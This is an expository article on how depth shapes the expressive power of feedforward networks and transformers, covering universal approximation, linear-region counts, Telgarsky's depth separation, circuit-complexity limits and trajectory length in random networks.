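# How depth affects what neural networks and transformers can compute

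## What depth and expressive capacity mean

The depth of a neural network is the number of layers its input passes through. Its expressive capacity, or expressivity, is the set of functions it can compute under some setting of its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Each layer works on the results of the layer before, so a network with more layers can build more complex functions from the same simple parts. The theory mainly covers feedforward networks, which take a fixed-length list of numbers, and transformers, which take a sequence of any length and form the core of nearly all large language models.

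### Feedforward networks

Each hidden layer of a feedforward network takes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each (an affine map, Wx + b), and then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to each result separately. One sum with its activation is a unit, and the network's width is the number of units in its widest hidden layer. The most common activation today is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

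A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how this works:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

At x = 0.25 only the first unit is on, and the output is 0.5. At x = 0.75 both units are on and contribute 1.5 and −1, so the output is also 0.5. Between 0 and 1, the graph rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak of 1 at the midpoint, then falls in a straight line back to 0. The peak is a hinge, a point where a unit switches on and the slope changes. The function is linear between hinges, and the output of every ReLU network is piecewise linear in this way. With several inputs, the hinges of the first layer lie along flat boundaries in the input space.

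The tent network has depth two, with one hidden layer and one output layer. (Some authors count only hidden layers, so depths in different papers can differ by one.) A network with d inputs, one output, L layers and W units in each hidden layer has (L − 2)W² + LW + Wd + 1 adjustable weights and constants (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*). The tent network has seven. In a large network, doubling the width roughly quadruples the count, while doubling the depth roughly doubles it. A comparison between deep and wide networks therefore means little unless we know what is held equal.

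Depth also adds no expressive capacity without a nonlinear activation between layers. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that two affine maps in a row collapse into one, since W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂). By the same argument, a hundred such layers can compute nothing that a single layer can't.

### Transformer layers

A transformer first turns each token of its input, a word or a piece of a word, into a vector that also encodes the token's position. Each layer then replaces this row of vectors with a new row of the same length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes a layer as two steps, attention and then a feedforward block.

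In the attention step, the layer computes a query, a key and a value for each position by multiplying its vector by three weight matrices. Position i's score for position j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function exponentiates each of i's scores and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The layer uses these weights to average all the values, multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to position i's vector. A layer usually runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel. In the feedforward block, a small ReLU network with one hidden layer processes each position separately and adds its output to that position's vector. Only attention moves information between positions, and in today's language models it does so only from earlier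 positions to later ones.

A single transformer layer can compute whether most of its input bits are ones. For the input 1, 0, 1, each position has a vector of three numbers, with the bit in the first place and zeros elsewhere. If the query and key matrices are zero, every attention score is 0, so the last position gives each of the three positions a weight of ⅓. The head reads the bits and writes their average into the second place, which makes the last vector (1, ⅔, 0). The feedforward block then computes ReLU(u − ½), where u is the second number, and writes the result into the third place. The vector becomes (1, ⅔, ⅙), and its third number is positive exactly when ones outnumber zeros.

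The same weights work for a string of any length, as long as the network can represent small differences. With n bits and n odd, the closest possible vote leaves only 1/(2n) in the third place, which is one reason why theorists often let each number in a transformer have about log n bits. The example ignores the content of the tokens when it sets the attention weights. With scores of 2, 0 and 0 the softmax would put about 0.79 of the weight on the first position and 0.11 on each of the others. (Real models also rescale the vectors between steps.)

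### Can compute, will learn, will generalise

Expressivity, learnability and generalisation are separate properties. Expressivity concerns whether some setting of a network's weights computes a given function, learnability whether training will find those weights, and generalisation whether the trained network will be right on inputs it has not seen. In *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) call expressivity a prerequisite for trainability, since training cannot find suitable weights if none exist.

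Jiao and colleagues write the separation as an inequality. The expected error of a trained network, above that of the best possible predictor, is at most

approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimisation error.

The approximation error is the gap between the best network of the chosen shape and the best predictor of any kind. The statistical error is the largest difference, over all networks of that shape, between performance on the training sample and performance on the whole population, averaged over possible samples. The optimisation error is the gap between the training error when training stopped and the lowest training error that the shape allows. Theorems about expressivity concern only the approximation error. Enlarging the class of networks can only lower the approximation error and can only raise the statistical error, because the largest difference is then taken over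 more networks. The inequality also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not cover a model that is trained on short inputs and then used on long ones.

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) show how much the three can differ. They trained small transformers from scratch on a range of simple tasks, some with up to 256 items in the input, and counted a task as solved at 90% accuracy after correcting for guessing. One task was parity, which means deciding whether the number of ones is odd. For eight bits, suitable weights are easy to write down. The transformer averages the bits, as in the majority example, and the feedforward block computes a zigzag function through the nine possible values of the average. Training did not find these weights or any others that worked. In five runs with 65,536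 examples, four-layer transformers reached between 49.7% and 59.1% accuracy on the training examples themselves, where guessing gives about 50%, even though there are only 256 different strings of eight bits.

Transformers consistently learned majority, and some that had trained on at most 32 bits still solved it at 256. On strings of brackets nested at most four deep, the models learned the task at every length they trained on, but none that had trained only on short strings stayed above the 90% mark up to 256. Altabaa and colleagues also note that several theories of expressivity correctly predict failure on parity but for the wrong reason, since the obstacle in these runs was optimisation. So when a model fails to learn a task, that is only weak evidence that no weights could solve it.

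### Universal approximation

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that networks with no hidden layer can represent only a narrow class of functions. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved the best-known theorem on expressivity, which shows that one hidden layer removes this restriction if the activation rises from 0 to 1. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, then proved that one hidden layer is enough exactly when the activation is not a polynomial, a condition that ReLU meets.

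For a continuous activation σ, the theorem runs as follows. Take any continuous function g on a closed and bounded region of the input space, and any tolerance ε > 0. If σ is not a polynomial, there are a number m of hidden units and weights aⱼ, wⱼ and bⱼ such that

a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

stays within ε of g(x) everywhere in the region. If σ is a polynomial of degree k, the sum is a polynomial of degree at most k however many units it has, and the theorem fails.

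In one dimension, the proof is similar to joining dots. Zhao gives a version with units that switch from 0 to 1 at a chosen point. A grid divides the interval from 0 to 1, and each unit adds the change in g from one grid point to the next. If g never changes more than twice as fast as x, about 200 units keep the error below 0.01. ReLU units can do the same with sloping segments instead of steps.

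The theorem does not specify how many units a network needs. With ten inputs, a grid of the same spacing has 200¹⁰ cells, or about 10²³. That count comes from one construction, and some functions need far fewer units. Jiao and colleagues cite a result of Andrew Barron's for functions that satisfy a condition on their Fourier transform. With m hidden units, the error for these functions falls at least as fast as 1/√m, whatever the number of inputs. The theorem itself gives no such rate, and Hornik and colleagues acknowledged this about their own version. They concluded that when a network fails in practice, the cause must be poor learning, too few hidden units or a target that the inputs do not determine. Leshno and colleagues stated that their paper did not concern learning.

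The universal approximation theorem does not show any advantage of depth, because one hidden layer can already approximate every continuous function if it is wide enough. Narrow networks can also be universal approximators if they are deep enough. *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (2017) proves this for ReLU networks with n inputs and only n + 4 units per layer. Width n is too small at any depth, according to *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation* (2020). Since either unlimited width or unlimited depth is enough, any advantage of depth has to appear when the size of the network is limited.

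### Two questions about depth

One way to limit size is to fix the number of inputs and units, then ask how complicated a function L layers can compute. For ReLU networks, a natural measure of complexity is the number of linear pieces in the function. The tent, for example, has two between 0 and 1. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that deep networks can produce a number of pieces that grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with their width.

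The other way is to fix the network and let the input grow. A transformer with L layers uses the same weights for ten tokens or ten thousand, so we can ask which problems it solves at every length. Length has to be unbounded because, with a maximum length, every problem has finitely many inputs and a large enough network could store the answers in a table. A given zigzag network for parity works only up to a fixed length, because each extra bit requires more hinges and so more hidden units. A single transformer that computes parity at every length needs a different construction. Strobl and colleagues list one by David Chiang and Peter Cholak that relies on a special encoding of positions.

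Strobl and colleagues give two reasons to study unbounded input length even though real models have a longest input. The limit keeps rising (it was 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo in 2023), and failures one would expect from theory already appear on short strings. For example, transformers failed to learn parity on 2 to 50 bits. Altabaa and colleagues have since traced such failures to training, which weakens that example but not the point about rising limits.

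### Circuits, families and classes

Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits to answer the question about growing inputs. A circuit is a loop-free network of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes n bits and outputs one. Its size is the number of gates, usually including the inputs. Its depth is the largest number of gates that any signal passes through on its way to the output. The circuit (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂) computes the parity of two bits and has size six, counting the inputs, and depth three.

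For longer strings, a circuit can check whether the number of ones is odd with less depth if it uses more gates. It can combine bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one bit is left. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 bits, and the depth grows as log n for n bits. Alternatively, the circuit can have one AND gate for every string with an odd number of ones and a single OR gate over them all. The depth then stays at three, but 20 bits require 524,288 AND gates. Constant depth would be no restriction without a limit on size, so the classes below allow only sizes that grow as a polynomial in n.

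A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at every input length takes a circuit family, with one circuit for each length n. Without further restrictions, a circuit family can solve some problems that no algorithm can. For example, suppose the input is always a string of n ones and the question is whether the nth computer program ever halts. No algorithm can decide this for every n, but the answer for each n is either yes or no, and a tiny circuit can have that answer built in. Strobl and colleagues use undecidable problems of this type to show why theorists add a condition called uniformity, which requires that one algorithm with very limited resources can construct the circuit for length n, given n. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), the limit is either logarithmic memory or a stricter condition equivalent to logarithmic time. Uniformity suits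 transformers because they normally use the same weights at every input length.

Three classes of circuit family matter for transformers, all with polynomial size.

| Class | Gates | Depth | Example problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR, NOT, with any number of inputs per AND or OR gate | constant | adding two binary numbers |
| TC0 | the same, plus majority gates | constant | are more than half of the bits ones? |
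| NC1 | AND, OR, NOT, with at most two inputs per gate | grows as log n | the order of five cards after n shuffles |

Addition is in AC0, even though a carry can run the whole length of the number. A carry reaches a given column exactly when some lower column has two 1s and every column in between has at least one 1, and a circuit can check all those possibilities at once. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in the 1980s that parity is not in AC0. Majority is not in AC0 either. Constant-depth circuits can compute parity if they also have majority gates or, more generally, threshold gates, which output 1 when at least k of their inputs are 1. For each odd k, the circuit checks whether at least k bits are 1 and fewer than k + 1 are.

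The shuffling problem is easy for a machine that reads one shuffle at a time and remembers which of the 120 possible orders the cards are in. A circuit can merge neighbouring shuffles in pairs, which again takes about log n rounds. Nobody knows how to solve the problem in constant depth with threshold gates. David Barrington proved that it is as hard as any problem in NC1, so a constant-depth solution would mean that TC0 and NC1 are the same class. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

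A transformer resembles the constant-depth classes because its number of layers stays fixed as its input grows. As He, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Ceiling of a Task*, a longer input makes the corresponding circuit wider but never deeper. William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and others made the comparison exact by showing that, with numbers of about log n bits, one pass through a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0.

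The growth reported in the first literature is compatible with the ceiling reported in the second, because the growth appears when L increases with the number of inputs fixed, while the ceiling applies when L is fixed and the input lengthens. Going from ten layers to twenty may greatly increase the number of possible linear pieces, but twenty is still a constant, so the deeper transformer remains within TC0.

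## How layers multiply the linear pieces of a function

Stacking copies of the tent network, t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½), shows how quickly depth can add linear pieces. Feeding one copy's output into a second gives t(t(x)), which has four pieces between 0 and 1 instead of two. As x goes from 0 to ½, t(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy's output rises and falls once. As x goes from ½ to 1, t(x) falls back to 0, and the second copy's output rises and falls again.

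Each further copy doubles the number of linear pieces, so L copies produce a sawtooth with 2^L pieces whose slopes alternate between 2^L and −2^L. The stack is an ordinary ReLU network with L hidden layers, because each copy's output is a weighted sum of two units and the next layer can absorb that sum into its own weights. Ten hidden layers of two units each therefore give 1,024 pieces.

With one hidden layer and one input, each unit adds at most one hinge, so k units give at most k + 1 pieces. A shallow network therefore needs at least 1,023 units to produce 1,024 pieces. It has at least 3,070 weights and constants, compared with 61 in the deep network. The deep network could use even fewer, since all its tents are identical. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, builds the same sawtooth from a recurrent network, which applies one block of three units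 repeatedly.

### Folding the input space

The tent gives x and 1 − x the same output, as if it folded the interval at its midpoint and stretched it back to full length. The first layer's tent maps the inputs 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 to 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and the second layer's tent maps all four of those values to 0.4. Later layers therefore receive the same value for all four inputs, so a hinge that the third layer places at 0.4 appears at all four points in the original interval.

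Folding also works with several inputs. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu, Cho and Bengio, 2014) illustrates this with the map that sends (x₁, x₂) to (|x₁|, |x₂|). The map folds the plane along both axes so that the four quadrants coincide, and whatever the later layers compute on one quadrant appears in all four. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013), by three of the same researchers, had already used the idea to show that deep networks can have many more linear regions than shallow ones with the same number of units, in the limit of many layers. The 2014 paper gives a much larger count that also holds for moderate depths.

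The count starts from a single layer. With d inputs, the flat boundaries of n units divide the input space into at most

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. Three lines, for example, cut a plane into at most seven regions.

For a network with L hidden layers of n units each, the 2014 construction splits every layer except the last into d groups of p units, where p is n/d rounded down. Each group folds one coordinate into p strips. Together the groups cut a cube of inputs into p^d smaller cubes and map every one of them onto the same full-sized cube, which the next layer folds again. The last hidden layer then cuts the cube with n boundaries in the ordinary way. The maximum number of linear regions is therefore at least

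p^(d(L − 1)) × R(n, d).

With two inputs and three hidden layers of ten units, this comes to 25 × 25 × 56 = 35,000 regions. That network has 261 weights and constants. A network with one hidden layer and the same number of weights and constants has 65 units and at most 2,146 regions. The weights don't have to be exact, since a small enough change to them leaves at least as many regions.

### Upper bounds on the number of regions

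Each of a network's N hidden units is either on or off, so the network has at most 2^N activation patterns and at most 2^N linear regions. For a network with L layers of width n and a fixed number of inputs d, Maithra Raghu and colleagues showed that the number of regions grows at most on the order of n^(dL). The folding construction achieves this order for any fixed depth.

Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, tightened the bound by keeping track of dimensions. Consider two inputs and two hidden layers of three units. The first layer makes at most seven regions, and if the second could cut each of them into seven, there would be 49. But where only one first-layer unit is on, the layer's output moves along a single line, and three hinges can cut a line into only four pieces. Taking this into account lowers the maximum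 to 40. In general, their upper bound is the sum of the products

C(n₁, j₁) × C(n₂, j₂) × … × C(n_L, j_L)

over all whole numbers j₁, …, j_L for which each j_l is at most d, at most n_l, and at most n_i − j_i for every earlier layer i. Later layers cannot recover a dimension that an earlier one has lost, so a narrow layer near the input lowers the bound more than a narrow layer near the output.

Serra and colleagues found that for a network with one input and layers of n₁, n₂, …, n_L units, with at least three units in each layer, the maximum number of linear pieces is exactly (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)…(n_L + 1). Ten layers of three units can reach 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576 pieces. For the example with two inputs and three layers of ten units, their lower and upper bounds on the maximum are 72,576 and 175,616.

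They also found that depth can reduce the number of regions. If there are at least as many inputs as hidden units, a single layer can realise every activation pattern, but a deep network with layers of equal width can't. With four inputs and four units, one layer gives 16 regions, while two layers of two give at most 11. The exponential advantage in regions therefore requires more hidden units than inputs, and even a small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs.

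Researchers have now counted linear pieces for many other architectures. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) covers ReLU networks whose weights take only three values. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026) covers Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which have adjustable one-dimensional functions on their connections instead of fixed activations.

Transformers are harder to count because softmax attention is smooth and has no linear pieces. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, study the limiting case in which each head puts all its weight on the position with the highest score. They hold the keys of N positions fixed and let one query position's vector vary. A single head divides the space of possible vectors into at most N regions, one for each position it could select, and H heads together make at most N^H. Over L layers,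 the maximum number of regions grows as

N^(kL), where k is the smaller of H and the vector's length minus one,

if everything except N stays fixed. With two heads, three layers and vectors of at least three numbers, doubling the number of positions multiplies the maximum by about 64.

This count leaves out the rescaling that real transformers perform between steps. Su and Liu also prove that when one score is well ahead of the others, a head with ordinary softmax produces nearly the same output as the limiting case. The approximation is poor for a head that spreads its weight widely, such as the averaging head that computes majority, whose scores are all tied.

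### Telgarsky's theorem

Telgarsky proved that a shallow network with far fewer pieces than the sawtooth cannot approximate it closely. Counting pieces is not enough to show this, because some functions can be approximated well with few pieces. For example, a few dozen straight segments approximate a parabola well, even though no part of a parabola is straight.

The 2015 version concerns 2^k evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, labelled 0 and 1 in turn. A network assigns the label 1 where its output is at least ½. A stack of k tents labels every point correctly. A network with l layers (including the output layer) of at most m units each gets at least one-sixth of the points wrong whenever

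m ≤ 2^((k − 3)/l − 1).

The proof only counts crossings of the height ½, and a piecewise linear function can cross that height at most once per piece. The sum of two piecewise linear functions has at most as many pieces as the two have together, and their composition has at most the product of the two numbers. Each unit sums at most m functions from the previous layer and then applies a ReLU, which has two pieces, so a layer multiplies the number of pieces by at most 2m. After l layers, the function has at most s = (2m)^l pieces.

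A function with s pieces crosses the value ½ fewer than 2s times, so the network's label is constant on each of at most 2s intervals. The correct labels alternate, so the network is wrong on at least a third of the points in any interval that holds three or more. At most 4s points lie in intervals with fewer than three. If m satisfies the condition above, 4s is at most half of the 2^k points, so the network is wrong on at least a third of the other half, or one-sixth of the total.

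In (2m)^l, the number of layers is the exponent and the number of units is only in the base, so replacing depth with width takes many more units. For k = 48, a stack of tents has 96 hidden units, while a network with two hidden layers of 16,384 units each still mislabels at least a sixth of the points. The example is also extreme in that single-precision numbers, with 24 significant binary digits, can't represent all of those points separately.

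*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the result from labels to average error. For every k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units whose output differs by at least 1/64 on average from that of any network with at most k layers and 2^k ReLU units. The theorem also covers units that take a maximum and, with a suitable limit on size, combinations of decision trees. In Zhao's sharper version, the deep network needs only on the order of L² layers and units, and any network with at most L layers and 2^L units has an average error of at least 1/32. For comparison, always answering ½ gives an average error of ¼. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) compares such results to the trade-off between depth and size in Boolean circuits.

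The advantage of depth in these theorems depends on measuring a network's size by its number of units. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) uses a norm that reflects the size of the network's weights. For the sawtooth with 2^L pieces, this norm is at least (2^L − 1)·2^L at any depth of two or more, or about a million for L = 10. This bound is half the sawtooth's total change in slope, which is 2 × 2^L at each of its 2^L − 1 hinges. By this measure, depth has little or no benefit for the sawtooth. Telgarsky had already warned in 2015 that a statistical analysis based on the function's steepness could hide the benefit. The number of units is a better guide than the norm to how much computation a network takes to run, but it does not determine how much data the network needs. The theorems also do not address whether training would find the sawtooth's weights.

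### Many pieces are not many functions

A region count describes a single function. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* presents the counts as evidence that adding layers improves expressivity more effectively than adding width, but they don't show that deep networks can compute exponentially more functions than shallow ones. The sawtooth, for example, is one function however many teeth it has, and it gives any set of points just one labelling.

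A deep network can't set its pieces independently, because they share weights. If we move the peak of the last tent in the ten-layer sawtooth from ½ to 0.4, all 512 teeth lean, alternately left and right. A general zigzag over the same 1,024 intervals is defined by 1,025 heights, but the network has only 61 adjustable numbers, so it can produce almost none of these zigzags. One hidden layer of 1,024 units can produce all of them. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* makes the same point about dimension, and suggests that this rigidity may help deep networks generalise.

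Theorists use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension to count functions. A network labels an input 1 if the network's output is positive and 0 otherwise. An architecture shatters a set of m points if, for each of the 2^m possible labellings, some setting of the weights produces it. The architecture's VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. A single affine function wx + b on a line has VC dimension two, because it can label two points in all four ways, but no choice of w and b gives three points, in order, the labels 0, 1, 0.

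Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, determined how this number depends on depth. Let D be the largest VC dimension of any ReLU network with W weights and L layers. For suitable constants c and C,

c·W·L·log(W/L) ≤ D ≤ C·W·L·log W.

Unless L is nearly as large as W, the lower and upper bounds agree up to a constant factor. So with a fixed number of weights, depth enlarges the set of functions a network can compute, but D grows only roughly in proportion to L. This growth depends on the activation. With step functions, which are constant between jumps, the VC dimension is of order W log W at any depth.

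The lower bound comes from bit extraction, a construction that stores many labels in the binary digits of one weight. A weight of 0.1011 in binary holds the labels 1, 0, 1, 1. The input specifies a weight and a digit, and the layers read and remove the weight's digits from left to right. Bartlett and colleagues read several digits at a time and so extract on the order of L·log(W/L) digits from each of about W weights. In this construction, deeper networks need weights with more digits. If each weight has only b bits, there are at most 2^(bW) settings of the weights, so the VC dimension can't exceed bW at any depth.

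Sauer's lemma, a standard result in combinatorics, turns a VC dimension into a count of labellings. A class of functions with VC dimension D can label m points, for m ≥ D, in at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, D) ≤ (em/D)^D

ways, where e is about 2.718. With D of order W·L·log W, this is at most a polynomial in m whose degree grows about in proportion to the depth. For fixed W and m, doubling the number of layers can therefore roughly double the logarithm of the bound. If a network could set 2^L pieces independently, it could shatter about 2^L points, and the logarithm would itself grow exponentially with L.

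A network with twenty hidden layers of two units each can produce a sawtooth with 1,048,576 pieces from 121 weights and constants. The explicit form of the upper bound from Bartlett and colleagues gives this architecture a VC dimension of at most about 21,100. By Sauer's lemma, the network can therefore label 1,048,576 points in at most about 2^149,300 of the 2^1,048,576 possible ways. Bartlett and colleagues also bound the number of labellings directly, which lowers the limit to about 2^37,300. The sawtooth's alternating labels belong to this small fraction of the possible labellings.

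Alongside the 2016 separation, Telgarsky showed that networks with on the order of k³ layers and units can fit alternating labels on about 2^(k³) points. But if the labels are random, these networks will almost certainly get at least a quarter of only about k⁹ points wrong (ignoring logarithmic factors), whatever their weights.

The exponential region counts are also maxima over all possible weights, and typical weights can give far fewer regions. Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025) proved in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* that a very wide network with one input and random weights has, on average, about as many linear pieces as hidden units.

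## Trajectory length, and what random networks do

The sawtooth needs carefully chosen weights, so it does not show how complicated the functions that deep networks compute usually are. In *On the expressive power of deep neural networks*, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016) studied typical networks instead. They argued that comparisons based on hand-picked weights concern one particular function and show little about an architecture as a whole. They took networks with random weights as the typical case because nearly all training starts from such a network.

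Each weight in these networks is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²/n, where n is the number of values the layer receives. Dividing by n keeps the sums about the same size in wide and narrow layers, so σ² measures the scale of the weights at any width. He initialisation, the standard choice for ReLU networks, sets σ² = 2. The biases, the constants units add to their sums, have variance σ_b².

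### Length, transitions and labellings

Suppose the input moves along a curve, such as an arc between two images. Each layer turns this curve into a new curve in a space with one dimension for each of the layer's units. The length of the new curve is the trajectory length at that layer. Raghu and colleagues proposed that trajectory length explains why three other measures of complexity grow with depth.

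One of these is the number of transitions, meaning how many times units move from one linear part of their activation to another as the input travels along the curve. A ReLU has two linear parts. Most of the experiments used hard-tanh, which has three because it equals its input between −1 and 1, stays at −1 below that range, and stays at 1 above it.

The number of activation patterns is counted over the whole input space instead of along a single curve. Raghu and colleagues proved that this number is at most of order n^(dL) for ReLU networks with d inputs and L hidden layers of n units. With two inputs and 100 units per layer, for example, each layer can multiply the number of patterns by at most 5,051. For hard-tanh the bound becomes (2n)^(dL), because each unit has two hinges. Both bounds hold for all weights, random or not.

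The remaining measure, the number of dichotomies, is the number of different ways the network labels a fixed set of inputs as one layer's weights move gradually from one random matrix W to another, W′, along W cos t + W′ sin t. If that layer is the first, each input produces the same statistics as an input that moves along an arc through a network with fixed weights. The number of dichotomies should therefore grow with depth in the same way as the number of transitions.

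Length and transitions are linked because the network's output changes sign whenever the curve in the last hidden layer crosses a certain flat boundary. With random weights, the boundary's position is independent of the curve, so a longer curve should cross it more often. In simulations of hard-tanh networks with various widths and weight scales, the number of sign changes was proportional to the curve's length.

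Raghu and colleagues also derived the growth in transitions mathematically for very large weights, which put nearly every hard-tanh unit at −1 or 1. In a network with n units per layer, a flip in one unit causes a given unit in the next layer to flip with a probability on the order of 1/√n. Each unit has n units below it, so it flips on the order of √n times as often as each of them does. The number of transitions therefore multiplies by about √n with every layer.

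The simulations of dichotomies used hard-tanh networks with σ² = 8 and 15 random inputs, which allow 32,768 possible labellings. The number of labellings the networks produced grew exponentially with the number of layers above the layer whose weights changed, but only slowly with width. In networks of width 128, total depth made no difference once the number of layers above was fixed.

### The bounds on expected length

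The 2017 version of the paper gives lower bounds on expected trajectory length for both activations. After L layers of width n, a curve of length 1 has an expected length at least on the order of

(σ·√n / √(n + 1))^L for ReLU, and

(σ·√n / √(s² + n·s))^L for hard-tanh, where s = √(σ² + σ_b²).

The curve must not run straight towards or away from the origin. In both formulas the depth is an exponent, while the width affects only the base. For hard-tanh with σ = 4 and no biases, increasing the width from 10 to 1,000 raises the base from 1.69 to just under 2. Biases that are large compared with the weights eliminate the growth.

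Raghu and colleagues tested the hard-tanh bound by passing a circular arc between two random vectors through random networks. The arc's length grew exponentially with depth, and it grew faster with larger σ² and wider layers, although the effect of width levelled off.

### Early layers in trained networks

If every layer stretches differences between inputs, a change in an early layer is stretched more times than a change in a late one. Raghu and colleagues tested this on a network trained to high accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time. Noise of magnitude 0.25 lowered accuracy by 70 percentage points in the first layer but by only 2 points in the fifth.

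In each run of another experiment, they trained one layer of a hard-tanh network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and left the others at their random starting values. The network had 100 units per layer and σ² = 2. They never trained the first layer, so that every run trained the same number of weights. Training an earlier layer gave higher accuracy on both the training images and new ones. A similar experiment on CIFAR-10, with 200 units per layer and σ² = 1, mostly gave the same order.

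The noise experiment fits well with the idea of stretching. The single-layer experiment is weaker evidence that early layers have more expressive power, because a late layer also receives its input through more random layers, which may scramble the image before the trained layer can use it.

Raghu and colleagues also used trajectory length to develop a new way to stabilise training. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values using their mean and variance over a small batch of training examples. In a network for CIFAR-10, they found that it shortened trajectories after the first few hundred training steps. They then replaced each batch normalisation layer with a trajectory regularisation layer, which penalises the length of a path through the examples in the batch. The network reached the same accuracy but took slightly longer to train. Trajectory regularisation can therefore replace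 batch normalisation in this network, but both methods also limit the overall size of the values, so the benefit may come from smaller values rather than shorter trajectories.

### Ordered and chaotic networks

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out when random networks stretch curves and when they shrink them. Their theory assumes very wide layers, in which averages over units become predictable. In a network with the smooth activation tanh, the mean square of the units' sums settles at a fixed value q*, often within four layers. From then on, each layer multiplies the squared length of a small step by

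χ = σ² × the average of φ′(√q*·z)²,

where φ′ is the slope of the activation and z is a random number from the standard normal distribution.

If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and nearby inputs become more alike with every layer. If χ is above 1, it is in the chaotic phase, and nearby inputs move apart. Their correlation takes about 20 layers to settle. Larger weights favour chaos, while larger biases favour order because they add the same amounts to every input. Without biases, the boundary between the two phases for tanh is at σ² = 1.

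In the chaotic phase, the length of a curve grows by a factor of √χ per layer. But a long curve can still be straight, so Poole and colleagues also tracked its curvature κ, adjusted for the width of the network. Each layer changes it according to

new κ² = κ²/χ + 3χ₂/χ²,

where χ₂ is the same average as χ but with the second derivative of the activation in place of the slope. The first term shrinks because stretching a curve flattens its bends. The second term comes from the curvature of tanh itself, which adds new bends at every layer. Curvature therefore levels off above zero while length keeps growing, so the total amount of turning along the curve grows exponentially with depth. Simulations with 1,000 units per layer closely matched these predictions.

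A shallow tanh network can match this growth only if it is exponentially wide. Poole and colleagues proved that one hidden layer turns a circle into a curve whose length is at most proportional to the number of units, whatever the weights. They also fitted random functions on a circle using the outputs of random networks. Deeper networks gave better fits, and widening a network with one hidden layer to 10,000 units did not reduce its error on the fastest oscillations.

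A ReLU has slope 1 for half of all values of z and slope 0 for the other half, so χ = σ²/2. At the standard setting, σ² = 2, a ReLU network lies exactly on the boundary between the two phases.

### Checking the ReLU bound on one layer

Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021) proved in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* that expected length does not grow with depth in ReLU networks at He initialisation. A calculation for one layer shows the main reason.

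Suppose the input to a layer of n units moves by a small step of length ε. Each unit's sum then changes by a random amount with mean 0 and variance σ²ε²/n. The unit passes the change on if it is on and blocks it if it is off. Reversing the signs of a unit's weights and bias switches it from on to off, or the reverse, but leaves the square of the change as it was. On average, then, half of the total squared change gets through, and the expected squared length of the step after the layer is

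n × ½ × σ²ε²/n = (σ²/2)·ε².

After L layers, the expected squared length is (σ²/2)^L times its original value. An average length is never more than the square root of the average squared length, so the expected trajectory length is multiplied by at most (σ/√2)^L. It can therefore grow only if σ² is above 2, and in very wide networks it does grow whenever σ² is above 2.

The published ReLU bound fails this check. With σ² = 2, 100 units per layer and 20 layers, its formula gives growth by a factor of about 930, while the calculation allows no growth. Hanin and colleagues traced the disagreement to a missing factor of 2 and confirmed the error with Raghu and colleagues. The proof in the paper's appendix gives a growth factor per layer of about (σ/2)·√(n/(n + 1)), but its last step drops the ½ as a constant. Because the ½ applies once per layer, dropping it inflates the bound by 2²⁰, or about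 a million, over 20 layers.

*Trajectory growth lower bounds for random sparse deep ReLU networks* (2019) repeats the erroneous formula, but it also uses a simpler method to prove its own valid bound that covers networks with many missing connections. The two valid lower bounds guarantee growth only for weights well above the standard scale.

| Growth factor per layer in a wide ReLU network | Growth for σ² above |
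|---|---|
| σ (bound as published) | 1 |
| σ/2 (bound with the missing factor restored) | 4 |
| σ/√(2π) (bound from 2019) | about 6.3 |
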